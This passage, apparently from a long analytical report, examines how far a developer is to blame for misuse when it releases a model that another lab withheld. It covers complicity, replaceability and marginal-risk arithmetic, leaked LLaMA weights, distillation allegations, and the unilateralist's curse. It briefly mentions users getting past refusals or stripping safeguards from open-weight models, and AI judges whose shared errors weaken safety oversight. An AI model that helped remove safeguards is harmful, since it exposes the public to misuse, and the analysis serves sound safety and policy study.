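Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) describes a bank robbery in which a gun dealer sells one of the robbers a shotgun and fails to check his police record. Kutz asks whether the dealer is among the people who robbed the bank. Like the dealer, a developer that ignores a warning skips a check. It cannot look up the records of a million anonymous downloaders, but it can check the model itself and ask the first lab what the warning meant. Leahy asked the lab in 2019 and heard more detailed examples of misuse within a day.

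The First lab bears some responsibility if nobody can find out what it meant. It may have a good reason to be vague in public, since a precise account of a dangerous ability could help people exploit it. That reason applies much less to telling another developer in private. If the First lab refuses to explain, and the Later developer tests its own model carefully and finds nothing alarming, the Later developer has done most of what anyone could reasonably ask. It would deserve little blame for a harm its tests missed, but it would still have to act once it learned of the harm.

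### The user's own choice

*Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), a study of developers in industry, found that its respondents wanted to prevent harm but passed responsibility to their users. One respondent, who worked on healthcare AI, felt more personally responsible than the others, particularly for some users' well-being. The study concluded that developers think of harm mainly as physical harm to people. A developer who thinks this way may take great care over a medical device but very little over a text generator, even though people can use it to commit ruinous fraud.

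One philosophical argument holds that the user's decision breaks the causal chain. Bazargan-Forward attributes it to the legal scholar Sanford Kadish, who drew on H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. In their view, nothing can cause a fully voluntary action, because the person could always have chosen otherwise. Other people can only influence the action by making it more likely. If so, the developer influenced the fraud but did not cause it.

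Kadish thought that complicity was a separate ground for holding helpers liable, needed because the law could not treat them as having caused the crime. So even a theory that gives the user's choice this much weight is compatible with blaming the developer for helping. Criminal law theorists disagree, however, about whether a helper must want the crime to succeed or need only know that she is assisting it, and the first requirement would excuse nearly every AI developer.

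Bazargan-Forward rejects the idea that free actions have no causes, and compares two murders to show why. In one, I ask a friend to kill my enemy, expecting a 60% chance that he will, and he does. In the other, I build a machine that has a 60% chance of killing my enemy, and it works. Bazargan-Forward argues that I am responsible on the same basis in both cases. The friend is also guilty, but his guilt does not reduce mine.

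The comparison shows that a person can be responsible for harm even when it also depends on someone else's free choice. However, both murderers want their victim dead, while an AI developer does not want anyone to die. A closer comparison is a machine that works well for most buyers but injures a few people at random. Many people accept such machines, including cars, if the makers have taken care and the benefits are large enough. On this view, a developer does not have to guarantee that nobody will misuse its model, but it must justify the risk, and the fact that criminals make their own choices is not enough to justify it.

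Bazargan-Forward allows that an earlier contributor may act less wrongly than the person who commits the crime, because the contributor's action is less likely to lead to harm. A shopkeeper with one customer can rely on this point more than a developer with many users can. Suppose each person who downloads a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of using it for fraud. If 100,000 people download it independently, the developer cannot know which of them will commit fraud, but the chance that at least one will is above 99.99%.

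The fraudster still deserves more blame than the developer, because he chose to commit the fraud. He deserves even more if he had to remove the developer's safeguards first, since that took a further deliberate step. How much this reduces the developer's blame depends on how hard the safeguards were to remove. A developer that knows people can remove its safeguards in an afternoon has not made misuse much less likely.

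### What AI researchers think

Surveys suggest that most AI researchers accept some responsibility for what people do with their systems. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed specialists in natural language processing, the field that produced GPT-2. Of those who took a side, 59% agreed or weakly agreed that it is unethical to "build and publicly release a system which can easily be used ...". The figure was 74% among women and 53% among men.

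The results cover 327 people, about 5% of those eligible, who had each published at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years. Americans were overrepresented. Michael and colleagues concede that the statement was vague, because the answer depends on how easy the misuse is and how the developer releases the system. Someone could agree with it while thinking of a program built to generate fake identities, and still see nothing wrong with GPT-2.

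*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey of 4,260 researchers from June and July 2024. Two thirds agreed that the creators of AI systems "should be held responsible for the real-world impacts of those systems". This result is not directly comparable with the earlier 59%, because those impacts include errors and bias as well as deliberate misuse. The response rate was 7.6%, and 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so the survey may be a poor guide to opinion inside the companies that build the largest models.

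Most respondents to the same survey also wanted advanced models to be open source, though O'Donovan and colleagues did not define that term. At least some researchers must therefore hold both views, which are consistent because a person can think that developers should publish models and also answer for what they publish. Agreement about responsibility therefore does not show that researchers want each other to withhold models.

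Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked about future duties rather than blame. In late 2025 they surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds, letting them revise their ratings after reading each other's reasons. The experts rated how responsible each group was for addressing a risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). Developers of general-purpose models received median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, and governments, regulators and standards bodies were rated about as high. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3. One expert compared AI developers to social media platforms, which the expert thought should be the main focus of concern about misinformation even though individuals share it.

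None of these surveys asked whether a developer takes on extra responsibility when another lab has withheld the same model. They support the idea that developers have duties, but don't show how those duties should be divided between the lab that first built a model and the one that published it.

### Many hands

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a similar difficulty in government, which he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson argued for judging individuals by their own part, rather than holding only the person at the top or the government as a whole responsible. The pensioner's case can be analyzed in the same way.

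| Party | What it contributed | What it could have known | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lab | The published method, and publicity | That others would probably copy the model | Publish less, or explain the danger better |
| Later developer | A working model | Whatever the warning and its own tests revealed | Test, limit access or decline to release |
| Supplier of computing power | The chips for training | Often little, unless the customer described the project | Ask about large projects and refuse some |
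| Hosting site | Copies for anyone who wanted one | Whatever the developer and later complaints told it | Remove the file |
| User | The fraud | That it was fraud | Not commit it |

The First lab tried to prevent the harm but also made it easier to cause. Shevlane explains that a method scientists publish "belongs to the literature", so they can demand a citation but have no right to stop others from using the idea. A First lab that publishes its method has therefore let others build on it, and cannot complain that someone made a replica without its permission. OpenAI also knew that people would try to copy GPT-2, and its secrecy attracted at least one of them. OpenAI's share of the blame would still be small, because it withheld the part that a fraudster could use straight away.

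A computing supplier's responsibility depends heavily on what it knows. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave companies that provide computing and data comparatively low responsibility. That seems right for a company that rents out thousands of standard chips without knowing what each customer is training. It seems too low for Google in 2019, which donated chips after Leahy had told its staff that he was copying GPT-2. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, another online summary of their theory, treats consultants as full partners in the wrong when they customise and install a database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people. Google was far less involved than that, but a supplier becomes more responsible as it learns more about a harmful project and does more to help.

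A hosting site usually knows less than the developer when the file is first uploaded, but that changes once someone shows it evidence of misuse. Lepora and Goodin suggest that a person who overlooks a wrong may not be complicit in it if her silence contributes nothing. A host cannot use this defence, because it keeps supplying copies.

The fraudster can bear more responsibility without the developer bearing less, although people often assume otherwise. Suppose that the pensioner lost £10,000 in a fraud that needed both the developer's model and the fraudster. Removing either one would have prevented the whole loss, so each made a difference of £10,000, and together these add up to £20,000, twice what she lost. Now suppose that two developers had published equally good models, and the fraudster could have used either. Removing one developer would have changed nothing, so neither made a difference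 individually, although removing both would have prevented the loss.

Bazargan-Forward gives a more extreme case, in which hundreds of criminals donate to a fund for hiring an assassin and raise far more than he costs, so no single donation was needed. If blame depended on the difference each person made, nobody who paid for the murder would be to blame for it. Kutz argues that the donors are responsible because they meant to take part in a common project, whether or not their own money mattered. This works well for the people inside a later developer. A member of a large research team can't escape responsibility for a release by saying that the team would have managed without her. It works less well between the developer and the fraudster, who have no common project, so the case for holding the developer responsible has to rest on what it contributed and knew.

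According to Lepora and Goodin, partners in a wrong each bear full responsibility for the outcome, and a robber who brings in a third accomplice does not become less guilty. Similarly, one party's duty to prevent harm does not reduce another's. The hosting site's duty to remove a dangerous file does not reduce the testing that the developer should have done. In the survey of 272 experts, both developers and governments could receive the top rating for the same risk, because the experts rated each group separately.

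Compensation, unlike blame, has a fixed total. The pensioner lost £10,000 and has no claim to more, so whoever decides who should repay her must divide that sum. This may be why it is tempting to compare responsibility to a cake. But a developer that pays £2,000 as its share of the compensation may deserve more or less than a fifth of the blame.

Some harms have no single victim to repay. In *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, Lawson (2013) asks how to blame contributors to wrongs that amount to more than the sum of individual acts, such as genocide, when none of them is guilty of the whole. A much milder AI example would be a flood of generated text that leaves people unable to trust what they read. Each developer could fairly say that its own model had not done this, but that would be a poor reason for all of them to ignore the problem.

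### Models taken without permission

Taking a model without permission is a separate wrong from endangering the public, and does not by itself make the model more dangerous. For example, two companies might sell models with the same abilities and safeguards, one trained independently and the other copied from a competitor through accounts opened under false names. The second company has wronged its competitor, but both models pose the same danger to customers and other people.

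In practice, taking the First lab's model can also affect safety. Someone who obtains the original weights has the same model that worried the First lab, so they cannot argue, as a replicator might, that their version is probably weaker. A copy may also lack some of the original's safeguards. Evading the First lab's access restrictions defeats a safety measure if the lab meant to keep dangerous abilities from criminals, but it is mainly a matter between the two companies if the lab only wanted to keep out competitors.

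In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied for them, under a non-commercial licence. It said this was partly to prevent misuse. Solaiman warned about file sharing that month but still considered such restrictions a useful barrier. About a week after Meta's release, someone made the weights public without permission. Meta had accepted a foreseeable risk of a leak, but the leaker is more to blame for deliberately turning a limited release into a public one.

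Developers who built on the leaked weights were responsible for what they added, but not for the leak, which they had not caused and could not have reversed by deleting their own copies. A model that follows instructions well is more useful to an unskilled fraudster than one that only continues text, so a developer who makes and publishes that improvement adds to the risk of misuse. The Stanford University researchers who built Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that followed instructions, took some care to limit this risk. They published their data and code in March 2023 but withheld the weights, and they soon withdrew their public demonstration, citing its cost and the weakness of its content filters.

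Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, that July and allowed most companies to use them commercially. After that, developers had less reason to treat the earlier restrictions as evidence of grave danger. The later release does not excuse the leaker, who could not have known what Meta would decide and had taken the decision away from the company.

The distillation allegations of 2026 are harder to judge because the facts are in dispute. Anthropic had withheld Claude's weights but was already selling access to the model. If the three Chinese developers it accused did use fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, they broke Anthropic's rules and deceived it. Whether they also endangered the public depends on which abilities they copied and what safeguards they put on their own models. Independent tests of the finished models could settle that question, which a count of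 fraudulent accounts cannot.

Even with permission, these developers would have been just as responsible for safety. If Anthropic had licensed one of them to copy a dangerous ability, the licensee would still have had to test its model and protect the public from it. Anthropic would also have been responsible, because it had agreed.

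## The argument that someone else will release it anyway

A later developer may admit that it knowingly published a dangerous model but deny that doing so made anything worse. The two Brown students who copied GPT-2 argued this way in 2019. Governments have defended arms sales on the same grounds. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* quotes Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, predicting in July 2002 that someone else would supply the arms if Britain did not.

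This is the replaceability argument. Applied to a withheld model, it has four premises:

1. Other developers can build an equivalent model.
2. At least one of them will release it.
3. This release therefore adds no harm to what would have happened anyway.
4. A developer is responsible only for the harm that its release adds.

If all four premises are true, the developer is not responsible for what people do with its model. But the developer could still be responsible even if it is right that a competitor would release a similar model, so each premise needs its own support.

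### Being able to release a model and choosing to

Sometimes the first premise needs no prediction, because equivalent models are already public. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes how OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before publishing it in August 2025. One test covered practical laboratory knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot, which anyone could already download, did about as well.

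A developer that builds an equivalent of a withheld model usually has no firm evidence that someone else will release one anyway. Its own success shows only that a group with its skills, data and chips can build one. The Brown University students who copied GPT-2 took their success as evidence that almost anyone could do the same, but Google had donated their computing.

Even if many groups can build a model, they may not release it. Leahy and several companies had models comparable to GPT-2 in 2019 and kept the weights private. Suppose that ten groups could each build an equivalent, and each has a 20% chance of releasing it within a year, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one releases it is then 89%. It falls to 49% with three such groups, or to 40% with ten groups that each have a 5% chance. The second premise therefore depends on how willing developers are to release a model,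 as well as on how many can build one.

Developers watch each other closely, so their decisions are not independent. Three labs might each reproduce a withheld model and prefer that nobody release it. But each would release its own version if it expected a competitor to do so, because holding back would then lose it customers and protect no one. If they all expect restraint, none of them will release the model, but if they all expect a release, all three will. Each can then truthfully say that someone else would have released it anyway, but this is true because they all acted on that expectation.

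The British philosopher Jonathan Glover describes a similar process, which he calls a spiral, in his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Polish translation in Glover, 2003). When people stop buying a currency, confidence in it falls, so even fewer people buy it. Spirals can also go upwards, as when votes for a small party persuade others that it could win. Glover concedes that we often can't tell where a spiral will begin or how fast it will go, but he thinks anyone who cares about consequences should take the possibility into account. A later developer can rarely know whether its release would prompt others to follow, but it shouldn't assume that it wouldn't.

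Refusing can also influence other people. Glover considers a scientist who is offered a job developing chemical weapons and knows that someone else will take it if he doesn't. By refusing on principle, the scientist may slightly change what his colleagues think of such work, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Glover admits that these effects matter less if the scientist is unknown. By the same reasoning, a large AI company that declines to release a model probably influences its competitors more than an unknown student would by declining.

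The second premise is most convincing when the developer can name a competitor that has trained an equivalent model and announced a release date. That is much better evidence than a general belief that somebody will release one eventually, though the competitor may still change its mind, as Leahy did.

### Measuring what a release adds

The third premise is about marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what would have happened without it. Some companies now use this measure in their release policies. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a six-step method for assessing marginal risk. They tried it on two kinds of misuse, using open-weight models to find software flaws automatically, which helps attackers break in, and making sexual images of real people without their consent.

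The first step is to specify who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. People looking for software flaws range from lone hackers to governments. The people making sexual images are mostly individuals and online groups, and their victims include people they know as well as public figures.

The second step is to establish how much risk exists without open-weight models. Hackers already had automated tools for finding software flaws, some of them free. People had long used Photoshop to make fake sexual images, and users of one Telegram bot had generated over 100,000 such images of women. The third step is to list existing defences. Companies protect their software with several layers of security and pay outsiders who report flaws. The non-profit Stop NCII coordinates the removal of intimate images across platforms.

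The analyst asks what open-weight models add only at the fourth step. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully used these models to automate the search for flaws. They also doubted that a company could reliably spot such misuse of a closed model, since security staff search for flaws too. By contrast, there were already several documented cases of harm from sexual images. Users could adapt an open-weight image generator to depict a particular person, and people with no technical skill could then use the adapted version.

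The fifth step is to ask how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk. Software companies can use language models to test their own programs more thoroughly. Image generators are harder to contain because many run on an ordinary laptop or phone, though platforms can remove the images and the model versions made to produce them. The last step is to state the uncertainties and assumptions. For software flaws, the analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools than attackers, and that improved models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

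Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open-weight models added little risk when used to find software flaws but considerable risk when used to make sexual images. The first conclusion applied to the models of February 2024, so a developer that releases a much stronger model would have to repeat the analysis. That conclusion also does not cover other cyberattacks, such as writing malicious software, which need separate analysis.

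The same paper examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. On their own, those six could not show whether open-weight models had increased the risk to society, though being incomplete did not make them wrong. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing alternatives, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) states that it is unclear how much risk open-weight models will add compared with closed ones. A later developer that relies on the third premise needs evidence that its release adds no harm, which a lack of studies does not provide.

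The answer also depends on what the released model is compared with. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the record of a meeting at Columbia University, summarises earlier advice to compare open models with closed models or with older technology. Comparison with a closed model can mislead when that model has been withheld. A replica may be no more dangerous than the model on the first lab's computers, but criminals cannot use that one, so it is more useful to compare the replica with what they could obtain without it.

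Existing tools are also a different baseline from tools that someone may release next year. The method allows hypothetical comparisons, so a developer may ask what would happen if a competitor released an equivalent model. But the developer should then state how likely that release is and how soon it would happen, as the sixth step requires.

A comparison made on release day can also go out of date. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* gives the example of DeepSeek's R1, which reasons through problems at length. If users can get past such a model's refusals, its better reasoning makes misuse more practical, and people who retrain it may weaken its safeguards further. Two models with similar scores on release day may therefore do different amounts of harm later.

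Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't determine whether to release a model. It does not compare the added risk with the benefits of release or the downsides of withholding, and it misses dangers nobody has thought of yet.

### A worked example

Suppose a model would cause 10 units of harm a month once public, and we count harm over 24 months. Releasing it today then leads to 240 units. If this developer does not release it, there is a 90% chance that another developer will, after an average wait of 5 months, and a 10% chance that nobody will within the 24 months.

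In the first case, this release brings the harm forward by an average of 5 months. In the second, it causes all 24 months of harm. The expected addition is:

10 × (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 24) = 10 × (4.5 + 2.4) = 69 units

The developer is 90% sure that someone else would release the model, yet its own release adds 69 of the 240 units, or about 29%. Of these, 45 come from the earlier start and 24 from the chance that nobody else would have released it. The result changes considerably with the assumptions:

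| Chance of another release | Average wait if it comes | Harm this release adds (of 240 units) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 months | 69 |
| 100% | 5 months | 50 |
| 90% | 1 month | 33 |
| 90% | 12 months | 132 |
| 50% | 5 months | 145 |

Even if someone else is certain to release an equivalent model, releasing one first still adds some risk unless the other release would follow immediately. A five-month wait is realistic for a model like GPT-2, since Shevlane estimated that OpenAI's caution delayed public access to an equivalent by four to seven months. The wait could be longer for a model that costs far more to train.

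The calculation assumes the competitor's model does no further harm if this one is already public. That could be wrong if the competitor's model is cheaper to run or better at some tasks. Suppose having both models available raises the harm from 10 to 12 units a month. This release then adds about 103 units, because criminals end up with two models instead of one.

It also leaves out defences that people build during the delay. Suppose the wait is exactly 5 months and defenders can use it to prepare, halving the harm to 5 units a month. If nobody releases the model today, the expected harm is then 0.9 × 19 × 5, or 85.5 units. An immediate release causes 240 units if defenders never catch up, which adds 154.5. If they can still halve the harm 5 months after an immediate release, that release causes 145 units and adds only 59.5. The delay is therefore most valuable when it lets defenders do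 something they could not do after a release, such as repairing software before attackers can use the model to find its flaws.

A release may also prompt competitors to follow, or give them code and data that help them build something stronger. It might instead help defenders, which would reduce the total harm. A steady 10 units of harm a month also poorly describes a model that will probably do no harm but might help someone start an epidemic. For such a model, a delay of a few months would matter mainly if it made the epidemic less likely.

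These figures are invented, and real developers would struggle to estimate them. But a developer that uses the replaceability argument is already estimating them, in effect putting the chance that someone else will release the model at 100% and the wait until then at zero.

### Whether blame depends on the difference made

The fourth premise has a serious defence in work on choosing a career. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) imagines Sophie, a doctor who saves ten lives a week at a charity. If she turned the job down, another doctor would take it and save nine, so she makes a difference of one life a week. MacAskill applies the same reasoning to harm. If Sophie joins a petrochemical company and causes no more pollution than her replacement would have, nobody is worse off because she took the job, and some people are better off if she gives away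 much of her salary.

MacAskill's conclusion is narrower than the fourth premise. He asks which career does the most good and does not claim that employees are blameless whenever someone else would have taken their place. He refuses to defend becoming a hit man or a concentration camp guard, although others would fill those jobs too. Glover notes that if "someone else would do it" worked as a general excuse, it would excuse contract killers and people who ran gas chambers.

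Releasing a model also differs from taking a job like Sophie's, because it does not stop anyone else from releasing another. Sophie keeps her replacement out by taking the post, since only one person can fill it.

The victims may also be different people. A fraudster who downloads the model in March may rob a pensioner whom a fraudster in August would never have contacted, so she would have kept her money if the model had been released later. MacAskill discusses a similar problem with a financial trader whose deals affect the price of wheat. Her replacement might do as much harm, but probably to different people. MacAskill thinks her career can still be justified, but only if she does not intend the harm and does significantly more good than harm. A later developer in her position would have to show that its release did enough good, as well as that someone else would have released the model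 anyway.

The philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Against Utilitarianism*, describes a harder choice. George, a chemist with small children, needs work and is offered a job researching chemical weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who is likely to pursue the research more eagerly, so George would probably reduce the harm by accepting. Williams thinks George's deep opposition to the work still gives him a strong reason to refuse, because a person's moral commitments are more than feelings to be weighed against other effects. Glover replies that someone who refuses in order to avoid doing wrong himself may leave other people to suffer the harm.

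AI companies can use the argument for George accepting the job to claim that a careful developer should release a model before a careless one does. The argument is plausible for a hosted service if it attracts customers who would otherwise have used a less careful competitor. It is much less plausible for criminals, who can use whichever service has the weakest safeguards. It is weaker still for open weights, because users can remove the careful developer's safeguards.

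The fourth premise has its strangest results when several developers release at once. Taking away one release would prevent nothing, as with the fraudster who could have used either of two models. If three companies publish equivalent models on the same day, and people use them to do 240 units of harm, the premise excuses each company because of what the other two did, and nobody is responsible for the harm. Philosophers call this overdetermined harm. Tomlin (2022), in *Impure Non-Identity Problem*, describes it as a puzzle in which people seem to cause harm together although no individual act seems to.

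Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, answered that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference by itself. On this view, the three companies are responsible because together they made a difference of 240 units. Parfit later withdrew the claim in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), and argued that we never need to appeal to the effects of what people do together. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, observes that Parfit's original argument rested mainly on intuitions about overdetermined harm.

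Even if Parfit was right the first time, his answer does not tell us how to judge each company. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Moral Mathematics*, criticised him for assuming that responsibility for individual acts is easy to assign when we consider only their total effects. We would also have to decide which companies belong to the set. The three that released clearly do, but it is less clear whether a fourth that planned to release the following week does.

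Most releases are not simultaneous, which weakens the excuse. Usually one developer releases a model, people misuse it, and the developer claims that a competitor would have released one later. The harm still came from a model that this developer chose to publish, and a prediction about what someone else might have done does not change that. The prediction may be a reason to blame the developer less, if it was well founded and the wait would have been short. *Complicity* and similar theories of shared wrongdoing, which focus on what a person contributed and knew, allow for less blame without excusing the developer altogether.

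Ordinary judgements of responsibility may also be a matter of degree. *If not me, then who?* (2024) proposes a psychological model that predicts people hold someone more responsible the harder that person would have been to replace. People could be mistaken to judge this way. But if the prediction is right, they treat replaceability as reducing responsibility gradually, whereas the fourth premise treats it as a complete excuse when the added harm is zero.

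Another objection is that a developer can act unfairly without adding any harm. Glover discusses a case in which eight people push a car uphill although six would be enough. If one stops pushing, the car still gets to the top, but the others have to work harder. Glover accepts that this is unfair to them. He does not think it unfair to skip voting in an election that one's party will win anyway, because nobody else has to do more. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on Glover's essay, points out that a critic could still call the non-voter unfair. A company that sells a capability its competitors are withholding is more like the person who stops pushing, because it takes customers from them and makes their restraint more expensive. This wrongs the competitors, separately from any danger to the public.

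### When the baseline keeps moving

A developer that measures marginal risk usually compares its model with what is already public. Once it releases the model, the next developer can include that model in its own comparison. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the predecessor of the 2026 survey, calls this a "boiling frog" problem. Each release may add only a little risk, but the risk can accumulate until someone releases an unacceptably dangerous model without noticing the danger.

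Suppose the risk of some kind of attack starts at 100, and every developer considers a release acceptable if it raises the current risk by no more than 5%. After ten releases the risk could be 163, and after twenty it could be 265. It could keep rising without limit, even though no single release raised it by more than 5%.

The total risk need not rise like this. If the first release added 5 units and each later one added half as much as the one before, the total would never reach 110. Better defences could also lower the total, and the *International AI Safety Report* notes that they could keep marginal risk low even as models improve. But a developer that looks only at the risk it adds can't tell whether the total is rising steadily, levelling off or falling.

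People can also mistake a very small contribution to a harm for no contribution. Glover illustrates this with a story in which 100 bandits raid a village where 100 people are about to eat lunch, each from a bowl of 100 beans. On the first raid, each bandit takes one villager's bowl. The next week, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. Nobody would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit goes home believing that he has harmed no one, even though the villagers have again lost their entire lunches.

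Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, we should count each person's fraction of it, however small. A bandit who took one bean from each of 100 bowls did as much harm as one who took a whole lunch of 100 beans. Similarly, a model that makes fraud slightly easier for a million people may do considerable harm, even if no single victim could show that it made a difference. This principle does not help when a release adds nothing, but it does rule out treating a small addition as zero.

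The report proposes deciding in advance how much total risk is tolerable and keeping that threshold stable. A developer could then see that the risk had risen from 100 to 163 even if its own release accounted for only the last few units. Some people would go further and compare every new model with conditions at a fixed date, such as before any open-weight model had the ability in question.

The objection to measuring risk from a fixed date is that it ignores the models released since then. Suppose the risk was 100 at that date, existing open-weight models have since raised it to 150, and a new model would raise it to 155. The total increase would be 55 units, but withholding the new model would prevent only 5 of them, because nobody can recall the weights already in circulation. A developer that withheld the model because of the 55-unit increase would deny people a useful model while preventing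 much less risk than that figure suggests.

The current baseline is therefore the right one for estimating how much a decision will change the risk, and the fixed threshold for judging whether the total risk is too high. If the total is too high, withholding the next model will not make it tolerable, and governments and companies will also have to improve defences. But the developer still has a reason not to add the extra 5 units.

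A developer should be especially careful about arguing that a release adds little to the risk from models already available if it released some of those models itself. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-2 in stages. If the August and November 2019 releases had together led to serious harm, OpenAI could not have excused the second by pointing to the first, because it was responsible for both.

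## Whether one developer should defer to another's decision to withhold

A later developer that has estimated how much harm its release would add must still decide how far to trust that estimate. The first lab examined a similar model and decided against release, and other groups that could have released one may have held back too. This gives even a careful, well-meaning developer a statistical reason to doubt its estimate.

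### The unilateralist's curse

When any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone, the person who most overrates its benefits tends to decide for all of them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse. Something similar happens at auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. The paper illustrates the curse with Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm and provide some hunting. Many other people could have done the same and had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

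In their model, everyone wants what is best for the public, but each person's estimate of the action's value contains a random error. Suppose that releasing an AI model has a true value of −1, a net harm, so nobody should release it. The developers' errors are independent and normally distributed, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of the estimates fall within 1 unit of the truth. A developer will judge the release beneficial only if its error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time.

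If five developers could release the model, the chance that all five judge it correctly is 0.84 to the fifth power, or about 42%, so the chance that at least one releases it is about 58%. With ten developers, it is about 82%. No developer in this example is selfish or more careless than the others, and errors towards caution are as common as errors towards release. But one release makes the model available, whatever the other four decide. If the release were instead worth +1, the public would miss out only if all five underrated it, and the chance of that is about 1 in 10,000.

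Real developers' errors are rarely independent, because they read the same papers and run similar tests. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the chance that at least one releases the bad model falls to 41% with five developers and 54% with ten. At a correlation of 0.9, it is 26% with five and 30% with ten. If they all make exactly the same error, the chance is 16% regardless of how many developers there are.

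Correlated judgments weaken the unilateralist's curse, but they also make agreement between developers less reassuring. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) warns that people who consult the same few AI models will share those models' errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Two labs that both use AI models to judge their safety tests may therefore agree because their models make the same mistakes.

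### Ways of not acting alone

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a principle of conformity, which says that people in this position should reduce their willingness to act alone, or to block others alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias.

The simplest approach is for developers to share data and reasoning before anyone acts, as Leahy did in 2019 before he dropped his plan to release a copy of GPT-2. But developers may not know who else has a similar model, and the information they would need to share may be dangerous. They may also still disagree after a full discussion.

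A developer that can't talk to the others can still require a higher estimate of a release's value before going ahead. A sensible bidder at an auction offers less than she thinks an item is worth, because she will win only if everyone else valued it less. Similarly, a developer should ask what the release is probably worth if its own estimate is the highest. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold for a case in which good and bad initiatives are equally common and people's errors are about as large as the real differences in value. Each person should act only if her estimate is above 0.54 when there are two people, or above 1 when there are four. If four developers each go ahead whenever their estimate is above zero, a release worth −1 has a 50% chance of happening. With a threshold of 1, that chance falls to 9%, and a release worth +1 still happens 94% of the time.

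Developers can also keep their own opinions and let the group decide, which Bostrom and colleagues call "comply in action, defy in thought". They might hold a vote, or each might act on a guess about how a vote would go. With five developers, even an arbitrary rule helps, such as letting the tallest person decide, because it leaves one chance of error instead of five. The table gives the chance that five developers release a model worth −1 under each arrangement.

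| How they decide | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 58% | 41% |
| One developer decides for all | 16% | 16% |
| They hold a majority vote | 3% | 11% |
| They average their estimates | 1% | 10% |

Pooling judgements helps in both columns, but it does not correct a bias that all the developers share. Suppose commercial pressure leads all five developers to overrate every release by 1 unit. A release worth −1 then looks good to each of them half the time, and a majority approves it half the time.

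That is one reason to give outsiders a vote. Bostrom and colleagues mention two others. People affected by a release may have a moral claim to be heard. Also, people who think a project is harmful may never have acquired the means to carry it out, so a vote limited to those who have the means will favour the project's supporters.

A shared body can make the decision instead of individual developers. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar, in California, produced guidelines in February 1975. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in November 2026 for "common limits" that labs would exceed only as they came to understand their models' behaviour, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders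 Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026). A national body would not be enough, because the most permissive country would then decide for the rest.

### How much a refusal counts as evidence

A later developer often has no vote to consult and must decide from its own tests and the first lab's refusal. Suppose it values a release at +1 and learns that the first lab valued it at −2. If the later developer trusts both estimates equally, the average is −0.5 and it should withhold the model. If it has good reason to give its own estimate three times the weight, the average is +0.25, which favours release.

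The first lab's judgement deserves more weight if the lab ran tests that the later developer could not, or consulted people who understand the harm well. It deserves less if the later developer has repeated those tests on its own model and found that it lacks the dangerous ability. The judgement can also go out of date. If a lab withheld a model to give software companies time to fix certain flaws, that reason no longer applies once the companies have fixed them.

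When several developers withhold similar models, their decisions are not always separate pieces of evidence that the models are dangerous. A reader commenting on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay against the principle of conformity, pointed out that a majority may have taken its opinion from one person. Few of the labs that withheld models like GPT-2 in 2019 seem to have thought them dangerous, so their restraint was poor evidence of danger. Separate tests by each lab that found the same danger would have been much better evidence.

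A later developer should also consider what the first lab gains from its warning. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic’s new AI model?* gives reasons to doubt the warning, since Anthropic built the model, ran the tests and stood to benefit if people thought it brilliant. But Anthropic reported specific findings, including a flaw that had gone undetected for 27 years. Google also joined the project to use Mythos for defence, although as a direct competitor it had little reason to help advertise Anthropic's product.

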